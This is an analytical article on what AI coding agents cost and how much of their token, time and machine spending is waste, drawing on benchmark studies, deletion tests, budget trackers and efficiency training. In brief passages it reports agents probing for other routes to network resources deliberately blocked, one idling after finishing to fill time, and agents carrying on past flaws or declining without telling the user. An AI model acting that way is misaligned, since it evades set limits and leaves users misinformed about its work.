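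Companies pay for review and maintenance through payroll, so they are unlikely to count them as costs of AI. Other costs appear on separate software bills. Patrick Anderson of the consultancy Protiviti gave IT Brew the example of asking Microsoft's Copilot for last night's sales. Copilot fetches the figures from Salesforce and, if there is a problem, opens a ticket in ServiceNow, so one request can incur charges on three platforms.

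Preventing waste costs money too. Eric Syphard of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton told IT Brew that several customers had spent more on agents that watch other agents, and on storing the data, than on the original application. Monitoring can catch expensive loops, but a company that ignores what the monitoring costs will overestimate its savings.

### More coding than releases

Companies could also judge their spending by what their programmers deliver. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's article on the study, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

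The gap between the two percentages does not measure waste. Suppose a team used to make 100 changes and ten releases a year, and with AI it makes 280 changes and 13 releases. Each release might now contain about 22 changes instead of ten, and users might benefit from all of them. Or each might still contain ten, with the other 150 changes abandoned or waiting for review. Both cases produce the same percentages. The 180 percent figure is also the top of a range, so it may not describe the same programmers as the 30 percent figure.

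Weak growth in downloads doesn't show that the extra coding was wasted, since a repair can help existing users without attracting new ones. Some of the extra coding may also have gone into reasonable detours. To find the waste, researchers would have to follow individual changes and record the tokens, machine time and review each one required, and whether anybody used it.

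## How much of the spending could be removed without loss

One way to look for removable spending is to give an agent the same task several times and see whether the expensive runs turn out better. Bai and colleagues did this with eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified four times in the same harness, OpenHands, for 16,000 runs. The researchers then ranked each model's four runs on a task from cheapest to most expensive.

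In the main analysis, the success rate rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. According to the paper's introduction, it falls at the highest cost, but only a supplementary analysis of output tokens supports this. The expensive runs contained far more repeated views and edits of the same file. Even on tasks that every model solved, about half of the file actions by heavy token users such as Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were repeats.

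These results suggest that expensive runs contain a lot of useless work, but they don't show that the agent could have stopped early. Suppose one run finds a bug at once and finishes in 20 rounds, while another starts with a wrong guess and needs 40. Both succeed, but stopping the second run at round 20 would have made it fail, even though its extra 20 rounds look like waste compared with the first. Some repetition is also necessary, since an agent that has changed a file may need to look at it again.

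### Luck and the choice of model

According to the paper's summary, runs of the same task can differ by up to 30 times in total tokens. That is the largest difference in the experiment, but on average, the most expensive of a model's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found a similar spread in 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five tasks from the same benchmark. Repeats with identical instructions and settings typically varied by a factor of 1.34, which is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. If costs follow a bell curve on that scale, the highest and lowest of four runs lie about 2.06 standard deviations apart on average, so the expected ratio between them is

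1.34^2.06 ≈ 1.8.

The average spread gives a rough limit on how much could be saved if every run cost as little as the cheapest one. Four runs at $1.00, $1.33, $1.67 and $2.00 cost $6.00 in total. At the lowest price, all four would cost $4.00, a third less. But nobody knows beforehand which run will be cheap, and the cheapest runs in the experiment succeeded slightly less often.

Switching models could save more. On the same tasks, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. Despite its higher token use, Kimi K2 was the least accurate of the eight models. The models ranked roughly the same by token use on the 230 tasks that all of them solved and on the 100 that none of them solved, so the gap was not simply due to some models attempting harder problems. Bai and colleagues conclude that efficiency is a characteristic of the model. That is reasonable,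 although every model ran in OpenHands, which may suit some better than others.

### Marking waste inside a run

Zeng and colleagues examined the text of agents' runs to find which tokens were unnecessary, because totals cannot show this. They recorded runs by six newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on four benchmarks covering customer service, software repair and general tool use. A second language model, acting as a judge, then read each complete run and quoted every passage the agent could have left out without losing useful work.

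The judge sorted the passages into strict waste (restating, duplicate fetching and padding) and detours. The difference between restating and reasoning can be small. An airline's agent is restating if it copies out the rule that basic economy tickets are not refundable, but if it writes that this booking is basic economy and therefore not refundable, it has drawn a conclusion, which the judge is instructed to keep. Running a test again after an edit does not count as a duplicate fetch.

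The judge has to copy each passage word for word, so software can check that the passage exists. It also has to name the later round that used anything it left unmarked. Zeng and colleagues did not tell the judge whether a run had succeeded, because knowing could have influenced its verdict. But they don't name the judge model, which makes its biases hard to assess.

Other researchers treat detours differently. Suppose an agent in a simulated household has to find a knife and first searches two drawers that don't contain it. *TrajEvolve* (2026) deletes a step from such a run, replays the remaining actions and counts the step as redundant if the task still succeeds. The drawer searches are redundant by that test but not under the definition in *LAMB* (2026), because the agent could not have known that the knife was elsewhere.

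The replay test gives a clear answer, but it would greatly overstate waste in coding. Reading a file changes nothing on disk, so a later edit would still work in a replay that skipped the reading, even though the agent might never have written that edit without seeing the file. A fairer test deletes the step and then lets the model decide what to do next.

### Three deletion tests

Zeng and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Kimi K3, the only one of their six models whose full reasoning is visible. They used software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and tasks from MCP-Atlas, in which an agent must choose among many unfamiliar tools.

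In the first test, the model continued a recorded run from a certain point, after the strict waste before that point had been deleted.

| Tasks | Point of deletion | Share of the model's text deleted | Solved in original runs | Solved after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% of the run | 19.8% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50% of the run | 14.2% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
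| SWE-bench Verified | 75% of the run | 15.9% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| MCP-Atlas | After turn 1 | 47.5% | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| MCP-Atlas | After turn 2 | 40.8% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| MCP-Atlas | After turn 3 | 32.0% | 71.8% | 73.2% |

The deletions made little difference except after the first turn on MCP-Atlas, where nine runs went from success to failure and none went the other way. If the deletion had no effect and changes in either direction were equally likely, all nine would go the same way only once in 256 trials. The judge had marked almost half of the model's text from that turn as waste. Restating a request may help a model plan before it has any results to work from, in which case the judge marked useful text as waste.

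Success is a coarse measure, because an agent can recover from a worse decision. The second test therefore looked at the next action. At each sampled turn, the researchers had the model continue 16 times from the original record and 16 times from a version without the marked passages. They measured how different two actions were by comparing the tokens in their tool calls:

distance = 1 − (tokens in both) ÷ (tokens in either).

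If each word counts as one token, the calls `read config.py` and `read utils.py` share one token out of three, so their distance is about 0.67. The effect of the deletion is then

shift = 2 × (average distance between the groups) − (average distance within the first group) − (average distance within the second group).

This measure is near zero if the deletion changed nothing. To test whether a shift was larger than expected by chance, the researchers shuffled the 32 actions between the two groups 2,000 times and compared the results.

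The third test removed waste while the agent was working. At each turn, a judge deleted restating and padding from the new reasoning, and the model then rewrote its reply and tool call from what was left. This judge did not look for detours, which often become clear only later. As a control in both tests, the researchers also deleted all of the reasoning.

| Result | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas |
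|---|---|---|
| Next action changed, marked waste deleted | 3.0% of turns | 10.5% of turns |
| Next action changed, all earlier reasoning deleted | 25.0% of turns | 37.9% of turns |
| Reasoning deleted by the judge during the run | 41% | 46% |
| Solved, nothing deleted | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Solved, restating and padding deleted | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| Solved, all reasoning deleted | 73.0% | 56.0% |

At the threshold Zeng and colleagues used, about 5 percent of turns would count as changed by chance alone, so the 3.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified is not evidence of an effect on individual turns. When they combined all the turns, they detected a shift, but it was 1.8 percent as large as the normal variation between continuations. The 10.5 percent on MCP-Atlas is about twice what chance would produce, so some of the marked text there probably influenced the agent.

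The third test is the most impressive, since deleting over 40 percent of the agent's reasoning barely lowered its success on software tasks. However, the test did not compare the judge's deletions with random deletions of the same size. Deleting all the reasoning lowered success on SWE-bench Verified by 16 points. If the harm grew in proportion to the amount deleted, deleting a random 41 percent would lower success by about 6.6 points, so the judge seems to have chosen well. On MCP-Atlas, the same calculation gives a loss of 4.1 points, and the observed loss was 2.7 points, so the judge's advantage there is much smaller.

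The test didn't save any money either, because the model had already written the reasoning before the judge deleted it, and the judging and rewriting used more tokens. Saving money would require a model that doesn't write the unnecessary text. Zeng and colleagues suggest using their labels to train one, but they haven't shown that it would still reach the useful 59 percent of its reasoning without writing the rest.

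### From 18 percent of output to a share of the bill

Across all the recorded runs, the judge marked about 18 percent of output tokens as waste. Detours made up the largest part of this waste for almost every model, so the share that an agent could simply leave out is smaller. The wasted share varied much more between benchmarks than between models and was generally highest on MCP-Atlas. Longer runs did not consistently waste a larger share of their tokens.

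The 18 percent is far below the 41 to 46 percent in the third deletion test because the two figures cover different text. The third deletion test covered only Kimi K3's reasoning on two benchmarks. The 18 percent covers all six models, and the judge saw at most a summary of the other five models' reasoning. If their hidden reasoning resembles Kimi K3's, 18 percent is too low for them.

Output is also only part of the bill. In the earlier 40-round example at Opus 5.5 prices, it accounts for $0.40 of the $2.18 total. Removing 18 percent of the output would save about 7 cents directly and another 3 cents because later rounds would resend less text. The total saving would be about 10 cents, or 5 percent of the bill.

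The share depends on prices and on how much the model writes. In Smékal's runs of Kimi K3, output made up only 2.7 percent of the tokens but 51.1 percent of the cost. Removing 18 percent of that output would save

0.18 × 51.1 ≈ 9 percent of the bill,

plus a little for the shorter history. For these two examples, then, the strictest reading of the 18 percent finding puts the possible saving between a twentieth and a tenth of the bill, even if an agent could avoid every detour.

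### The input that the judge did not count

The judge marked only text that the agent wrote, so its count of waste leaves out most of the cost of a duplicate fetch. In the earlier example, where an agent rereads a 5,000-token file in round 10 of 40, the call might contain 50 tokens and cost a tenth of a cent. The count would include that call but not the duplicate text, which costs about 5.5 cents.

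*TraceLite* (2026) found that in runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, 41.75 percent of tool results overlapped with another result in the same run. In one case, two steps returned the same list of code changes. The percentage doesn't measure how much of the input could be removed, because it is a share of results rather than tokens, and a small overlap between two long results counts as much as an exact copy.

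*Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an agent could save by trimming its history. After each step, the harness checked the length of the step two places back. If that step contained more than 500 tokens, GPT-5 mini, a cheap model, replaced useless, repeated or outdated material with a short note. In one example, it cut a list of test results from 1,995 tokens to 259 by omitting the tests that passed and keeping the one failure.

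In tests with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of software tasks, this reduced total input by 39.9 to 59.7 percent and cost by 21.1 to 35.9 percent, including the cost of GPT-5 mini. The success rate changed by between −1 and +2 percentage points. Cost fell less than input because output cost the same and each change to the history invalidated part of the cache. Savings may be smaller on models with a larger cache discount, such as Opus 5.5.

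Unlike Zeng and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues included a random control. While tuning the method on 100 tasks, they compared careful trimming with deleting a random 75 percent of the same material and with deleting all of it.

| Treatment of long, older steps | Tasks solved | Average steps | Total cost compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 65% | 39.7 | 100% |
| Trim with GPT-5 mini | 65% | 38.9 | 78% |
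| Delete 75% at random | 64% | 45.0 | 79% |
| Delete everything | 58% | 45.4 | 66% |

Random deletion did almost as well as the careful method on success and cost. Agents that lost something important usually fetched it again, which is why they needed about 13 percent more steps. An unchanged success rate is therefore weak evidence that the deleted text was useless, because the agent may have had to fetch it again. The number of steps is better evidence here, and it was lower with the careful method.

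Trimming also works better on some tasks than on others. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared 65 ways of shortening the history in nearly 35,000 runs by three open models. With a Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified, replacing older tool results with a short placeholder cut tokens by 43 percent and running time by 21 percent, while the success rate stayed about the same. Summarising the history saved a similar number of tokens but lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points.

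On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 11 of the 12 methods in the main comparison lowered the Qwen model's success rate by 5 to 13 points. All 12 made the agent slower, and some that cut tokens by about two-thirds took 20 to 80 percent longer.

Some estimates of waste are higher, but they use different units. *CARE-PO* (2026) reports that a judge found 61 percent of a small model's tool calls redundant in one set of runs and 68 percent in another. The judge counted a call as redundant if the agent could have skipped it or merged it with a neighbouring one. Two searches that an agent could have combined may both be useful, and merging them would save a round without removing any information. The model had only 9 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), so the result is weak evidence about the much larger models that most companies use.

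### Paying for more thought

Zeng and colleagues also ran Kimi K3 on the same tasks at four effort settings, from no reasoning to the maximum, and added up the output tokens across all the tasks.

| Change in setting | Change in output tokens | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| None to low | −1.48 million | Slight improvement |
| Low to high | +0.99 million | From 69.7% to 78.4% |
| High to maximum | +0.80 million | No measurable improvement |

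Turning reasoning off produced no real saving, because the model reasoned in its visible replies and tool calls instead. On two of the benchmarks, it wrote about 12 times as much in them as it did at low reasoning effort.

Raising the setting from low to high was useful overall, although 69 percent of the extra tokens went to tasks whose outcome did not change. A user can't avoid spending those tokens without knowing in advance which tasks need more thought. Raising the setting from high to maximum is harder to justify, because 81 percent of the extra tokens went to tasks whose outcome did not change and only 12 percent went to tasks that failed at high but succeeded at maximum.

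Yet the judge considered most of the text at the maximum setting useful. On tasks that the model solved at both high and maximum effort, the maximum setting cost 1.62 times as much, while the share of waste rose only from 23.7 to 24.9 percent. Applying these shares to the cost, for every dollar spent at high effort, the maximum setting adds about 17 cents of waste and 45 cents of spending that counts as useful, even though the model solved the same tasks without it.

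The judge may have been right about individual passages. Each step in a long argument can support the next, so deleting one would do harm, even though a different, shorter argument would have reached the same answer. Looking for removable passages within a run will miss this kind of excess. Choosing the high setting instead would save 38 percent of the cost on these tasks, more than the judge's entire estimate of waste.

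Smékal's results support this. Maximum effort cost 3.6 to 6.5 times as much as low effort, depending on the task. On four of the five tasks, Kimi K3 succeeded in at least 98 percent of runs across the three settings he tested combined. Low effort must therefore have succeeded at least 94 percent of the time, and maximum effort could have added six points at most. Using low effort on those four tasks would have saved 72 to 85 percent of the cost of maximum effort. However, those tasks were unusually easy for the model, and a user who chose low effort for everything could lose gains like the 8.7 points in the larger experiment.

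Cutting the reasoning off after a fixed length would be a cruder solution. Zeng and colleagues found that, on most benchmarks, the wasted share was highest early in a run and lower towards the end, so a cut at the end would remove some of the most useful reasoning. At higher effort, the model also took fewer detours but repeated itself more.

### One model in five harnesses

Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi K3 at the same effort setting in five harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw, OpenHands, Hermes and Kimi Code CLI) to separate the harness's effect from the model's. The model wrote more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another on the same tasks. Harnesses with less waste did not consistently solve more tasks.

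The researchers traced some of the waste to specific faults. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenCode, OpenClaw and Kimi Code CLI opened the shell in the wrong Python environment, so the libraries a project needed were missing. In many runs, the agent hit import errors and tried again. Kimi Code CLI also offered the model a timeout value that its own software then rejected, so the model had to repeat the call. Better judgment by the model would not have prevented the first error in either case.

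The Python fault may be less common outside the experiment. Benchmarks often package each project in a particular way, and a developer who starts the same harness from a correctly prepared terminal might never run into it. Still, the fault shows that a small configuration error can make a model look indecisive in the record of a run.

OpenClaw offered many more tools than the other harnesses but had only moderate waste, so the number of tools did not explain the differences. A few very long runs also raised the averages. On MCP-Atlas, about 10 percent of the OpenHands runs accounted for 73 percent of all its turns, so limiting the length of those runs could save more than slightly improving every run.

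Other waste persisted across harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K3 often wrote out what it remembered as the project's real fix and later abandoned it. It did this at nearly the same rate in every harness, but hardly ever on MCP-Atlas. The SWE-bench Verified tasks come from well-known public projects, so the model may have seen the fixes during training. This habit would be hard to remove by changing the harness.

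### Busy failures and idle machines

The harness experiment also revealed a serious weakness in the measure. When Zeng and colleagues cut off the agents' internet access on SWE-bench Verified, the agents kept retrying installations and looking for other ways to reach the blocked resources. They wrote substantially more, but their measured share of waste went down.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent normally writes 10,000 tokens, and the judge marks 2,000 of them, or 20 percent, as removable. Without a network, the agent writes another 15,000 tokens in failed attempts. Each attempt tries something slightly different and looks reasonable on its own, so the judge marks only 1,500 of the additional tokens. The removable share falls to 3,500 out of 25,000, or 14 percent, which makes the agent appear more efficient even though it wrote more tokens and was no more useful.

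Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that the harness should detect such constraints, report them to the model and end a run that cannot succeed. The limitation matters because the runaway loops that companies fear can consist largely of plausible attempts. If the accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in costs had varied its repairs slightly each time, the judge might have marked only some of them as waste.

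The measure also leaves out the cost of machine time, so the $192 hang described earlier would count as zero waste, and the $288 of duplicate training jobs would count as a few dozen wasted tokens.

It also leaves out the time a person needs to review an oversized result such as the inflated age check. The deletion tests cannot correct for this because they count any repair that passes the project's tests as a success.

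### Dividing the blame

The two main studies measured different things, so their findings about the model's effect are compatible. Bai and colleagues found stable differences between models in the number of tokens used, while Zeng and colleagues found that the proportion wasted varied more between benchmarks than between models. A model can write five times as much as another and still waste the same proportion.

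The amount an agent writes often matters more than the share that is waste. Zeng and colleagues found that in over 45 percent of tasks, one agent wasted more tokens than another wrote in total to solve the same task. Suppose the first agent writes 50,000 tokens, of which 10,000 are waste, and the second solves the task with 9,000. Deleting the first agent's waste would save 20 percent of its output, but using the second agent would save 82 percent. This is good evidence that the model accounts for a large part of the spending, though the comparison takes the most favourable pair for each task, and nobody can be sure beforehand which agent will be economical.

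The harness experiment supports the other side in the cases where the researchers found a specific fault. It gives less support to the broader claim that a better harness would remove most waste, because some of the model's habits persisted in all five harnesses. The experiment used only Kimi K3, so it cannot show whether another model would have noticed the wrong Python environment and corrected it after one error. Testing several models in several harnesses on the same tasks would answer that, but Bai and colleagues varied only the model, and this part of Zeng and colleagues' work varied only the harness.

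Waste that seems to come from the task can also depend on the tools and instructions people give the agent. MCP-Atlas is wasteful largely because its agents have to explore a big collection of unfamiliar tools, and a company could give its agents fewer tools or describe them better. Smékal tested the effect of instructions by reducing a full specification to a short description of what the user needed. Average cost rose by 29.7 percent, with no measurable change in success. The increase ranged from 13 to 115 percent across tasks. Because there were only five tasks, the average is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 59 percent.

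But more detail did not always help. Removing the list of edge cases, the assumptions or the general success criteria made no measurable difference. Of the individual sections, the concrete examples of what the software should do in particular cases had the clearest effect, and without them the agent needed 7 percent more turns. At low effort, the least structured prompt, a pasted log of the failing tests, was the cheapest on four of the five tasks.

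## Whether agents can foresee their costs and know when to stop

If agents could judge how much time, computing power and tokens they use, a user could set a budget and let the agent manage its work within it. The agent would need four abilities: estimating its usage before starting, tracking how much of the budget remains as it works, recognising when a task is finished, and recognising when a task is hopeless. These abilities need separate tests because an agent can be good at one and poor at another.

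### Estimating the cost beforehand

Bai and colleagues asked the eight models from their spending study to predict their own token use. Each model ran as an agent and could look through the project and run commands before answering. The researchers told it to divide the work into stages and estimate the input, output and total cost. Each model made three predictions for each of the 500 tasks.

The predictions were only loosely related to actual token use. The highest correlation, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.39 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Input tokens were usually harder to predict, although Kimi K2 reached 0.38. Every model tended to underestimate token use, especially for input.

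The estimates also cost money. GPT-5.2's estimates cost less than 6 percent as much as the task itself, and Sonnet 4.5's cost 32 percent as much. Estimates from Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task, so doing the task and measuring its cost would have been cheaper.

A correlation measures whether high estimates go with high costs, but not whether the estimates are the right size. Suppose an agent makes these four predictions:

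| Task | Estimate | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| B | $0.40 | $2.00 |
| C | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| D | $1.60 | $8.00 |

The correlation between estimated and actual spending is exactly 1, so a manager could safely use the estimates to decide which tasks need approval. But a budget set at the estimate would stop every run after a fifth of the necessary spending.

Multiplying by five would fix these estimates because the error is constant. At a correlation of 0.39, rescaling hardly helps. Even after the best straight-line correction, the typical error is

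√(1 − 0.39²) ≈ 0.92

times as large as the error from guessing the average cost for every task. Ranking suffers too. If estimates and costs followed bell curves, the estimates would identify the more expensive of two tasks about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. That may be enough for a rough warning about expensive tasks, which is the use Bai and colleagues propose.

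Human experts don't foresee token use well either. Of the tasks they expected to take a developer under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour.

Newer models make the opposite mistake about time, usually overestimating it. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 how long each of 222 tasks would take, then timed separate runs. Between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts were too high. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, but the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

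Fable's forecasts were the most accurate, but they were still typically off by a factor of 2.6, so a task forecast to take 15 minutes could easily take six minutes or 39. Sol overestimated by a fairly steady factor of three, which a harness could partly correct. Models may overestimate because their training data contains many examples of how long tasks take people and few of how long tasks take models, but the experiment did not test this.

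### Tracking what is spent and what remains

An agent can find out how much it has used if the harness provides a clock or a counter. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three agents how long their finished runs of 23 tasks had taken. The answers were almost exact when the agents had a tool that reported elapsed time. Sol's typical error was 7 percent when it had only the timestamps and tool durations that normally appear in a session. Without these cues, Sol's answers were off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's by a factor of about 2.6. Ordinary timestamps seem to be enough for current models to judge roughly how much time has passed.

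How much more an agent will use is harder to judge because it depends on work the agent hasn't done. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded runs by five models without telling the models about a budget. They then replayed each run up to every turn, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked it to give a range for how much more it would need or answer "impossible". The tasks were software repairs, search questions, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space.

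On successful software repairs, the share of predicted ranges that contained the true remaining cost varied from 6.5 percent for Qwen3-235B to 44.3 percent for GPT-5.2 Instant. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks, but its ranges contained the true cost only 30.3 percent of the time. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, estimates that missed were more often too low than too high. Later estimates were not reliably better than early ones, even though the model had seen more of the work.

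*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether showing an agent its budget improves its decisions. The paper's Budget Tracker adds a few lines after every tool result, listing how many calls the agent has used and how many remain for each tool. It also gives brief advice at the start on how to use a large or small budget. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure information online. The last column is the cost divided by the share of correct answers.

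| Setup | Limit per tool | Correct | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 calls | 10.3% | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| Tracker | 10 calls | 12.8% | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |
| No tracker | 100 calls | 12.6% | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the agent with the tracker was as accurate as it was with the larger allowance, at 31 percent less cost. But at the same limit of ten calls, the agent spent 31 percent more with the tracker than without it. The saving came from the tight limit, and the tracker prevented the loss of accuracy that the limit would otherwise have caused.

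Agents without a budget tracker often stopped too early. Raising their limit from 30 calls to 100 increased the average number of searches only from 13.8 to 14.2, because they stopped when they concluded that they had a good answer or were stuck. A budget tracker can therefore correct underuse as well as overuse, so a user who adds one to save money may get a larger bill.

Some budget displays also require the agent to forecast its token use. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the prompt shows the remaining tokens after each step, and the agent must state how many the next step will use. Forecasting one step is easier than forecasting a whole task, and the agent can compare each forecast with the actual number one step later.

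### Recognising a finished task

An agent that stops at its first plausible answer can stop too soon, so some work that looks unnecessary is useful. Liu and colleagues also built BATS, a system that plans around the remaining budget and checks each proposed answer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 18.7 percent on BrowseComp when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, and 24.6 percent when it kept using the budget to look for alternatives.

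Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested the opposite problem by telling agents to work on a task for a full set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs, Sol in 39 percent and Fable in 4 percent. When the requested time was 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long on the same task, Sol five times and Fable 1.9 times.

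The extra time seldom improved the result. When the requested time increased from the shortest to the longest, Astra's score rose on 23 percent of tasks, and for all three models the score stayed the same on nearly two-thirds of tasks. Fable often saved time without hurting the result by stopping when it considered the work complete. But on one computer-use task, it stopped with a score of 36 percent when asked to work for 15 minutes and reached 100 percent when asked to work for an hour.

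Keeping to the requested time can itself be wasteful. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent slept after it appeared to have finished, and in 74 it rechecked earlier work. Some of the checks may have been useful, but sleeping only kept the machine occupied. The user is partly responsible, because the instruction asked for a full period of work and did not mention returning early.

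The differences depend more on the model than on the harness. Astra adjusted its working time to the request much more closely than Fable did, both when they ran in Claude Code and when they ran in Codex. This supports the view that some wasted time is due to the model, although the comparison covered only requests of up to 80 minutes.

### Recognising a hopeless task

In their study of token use, Bai and colleagues compared the 100 tasks that every model failed with the 230 that every model solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used under 0.5 million extra tokens on the failed tasks, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million extra. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models have no reliable way to recognise an unsolvable task and stop.

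However, nobody showed that these tasks were impossible, and an agent should do more work on a harder task before giving up. The difference between models is better evidence of waste, because Kimi K2 did more work than GPT-5 on the same 100 tasks but solved no more of them.

A fairer test uses tasks that have no solution. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9 percent. Thirteen of those successes came from one task, in which no robot gripper could pick up a ball. The agents wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, but that is unsurprising because they rarely gave up at all. At least one of the models tested, GPT-4o, is old.

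More recent models still often fail to stop when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single flaw, such as a broken tool or contradictory records, that should have made the agent decline or ask a question. On average, the models handled 80.6 percent of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1 percent of the flawed ones.

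Some flaws became visible only during the work. In 74 percent of the failures on these tasks, the agent had seen the problem in a tool result and carried on, so it already had the information a better display could have provided. Only Opus 4.7 did better on the flawed tasks than on the sound ones, with 79.0 percent against 76.5 percent.

Stopping is also of limited use if the agent doesn't report it. In 17.8 percent of the attempts at flawed tasks, the agent avoided the harmful action but never told the user that it was declining or needed an answer. A user who gets no explanation may start the same task again. The tests measured whether it was right to proceed, not how much time, computing power or tokens proceeding would use.

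### Training agents to spend less

The optimistic view is that models use more resources than they need because nobody has trained them to use less. *DEPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two small models (7 and 8 billion parameters) in a simulated online shop and a grid world where the agent follows simple commands.

They first had each model imitate successful runs. They then trained it to prefer good runs over weaker ones, having selected the good runs partly for having few steps and shortened their text. DEPO adds a bonus for each good run:

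bonus = *a* ÷ (average tokens per step) + *b* ÷ (number of steps).

With *a* and *b* both set to 3, as they were for the Llama model, cutting a run from five steps to four raises the bonus by 0.15. Halving the text per step from 100 tokens to 50 raises it by only 0.03. Weaker runs receive no bonus, so the agent cannot earn one by giving up early.

The table gives the success rate and the average number of tokens generated per run. For the results in the "Budget in the prompt" column, the researchers only stated a token budget in the prompt, without the preference training.

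| Model and test | Imitation only | Budget in the prompt | Preference training | Preference training with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, shop | 47%, 840 | 42%, 791 | 48%, 776 | 50%, 633 |
| Llama, grid | 77%, 836 | 82%, 783 | 87%, 342 | 88%, 327 |
| Qwen, shop | 44%, 1,014 | 42%, 803 | 54%, 886 | 56%, 726 |
| Qwen, grid | 47%, 2,062 | 59%, 1,780 | 58%, 1,199 | 75%, 893 |

Training worked better than the prompt, which saved tokens but lowered the success rate in the shop. Chen and colleagues' headline saving of 60.9 percent is for Llama in the grid world, measured against imitation training alone. Preference training without the bonus achieved nearly all of that saving, and the bonus reduced tokens by only another 4 percent. In the other three cases, the bonus contributed between 18 and 26 percent. The results show that agents can use fewer tokens and also succeed more often, but successful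 runs here took fewer than ten steps, and much more can go wrong in a large coding project.

Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to estimate costs. On the puzzle game Sokoban, imitating correct examples raised its accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent. Predicting the number of remaining tokens was harder. After further training with reinforcement learning, 47 percent of its predicted ranges contained the true number. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely, and in some cases the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. Models trained on one kind of task kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score when tested on another.

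The pessimistic argument is that an agent that misjudges its progress will also misjudge whether its remaining budget is enough. Suppose an agent has spent 40 rounds on a bug and expects to need ten more. If it is looking in the wrong file, a display showing 20 rounds left will falsely reassure it. The evidence supports this argument for long, unfamiliar tasks, where the agent has to judge its own progress. The optimistic view is better supported for short tasks that resemble the training examples, and for quantities that the harness can measure.

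### The price of giving up too early

In runs that eventually failed, the models Lin and colleagues tested still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run the first time the model answered "impossible".

| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms per prediction |
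|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The rule lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. It saved a surprisingly large share of tokens given how late the models usually recognised failure. GPT-5.2 saved 64 percent of the tokens by stopping 58 percent of the runs, which is possible only if it ended some of the longest runs early.

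The false-alarm rates are small, but they apply to each prediction, so the risk can add up over a run. If Opus 4.7's false alarms were independent, a successful run with 12 predictions would have a 23 percent chance of ending early. Success fell by much less than that, so the false alarms must have clustered in a few runs. The risk could still grow in runs with hundreds of rounds.

The savings also exclude the cost of asking the questions. In the earlier 40-round run at Opus 5.5 prices, asking a separate question after every round and getting a 200-token answer would add about 94 cents to a bill of $2.18. Asking every ten rounds would add 7 cents.

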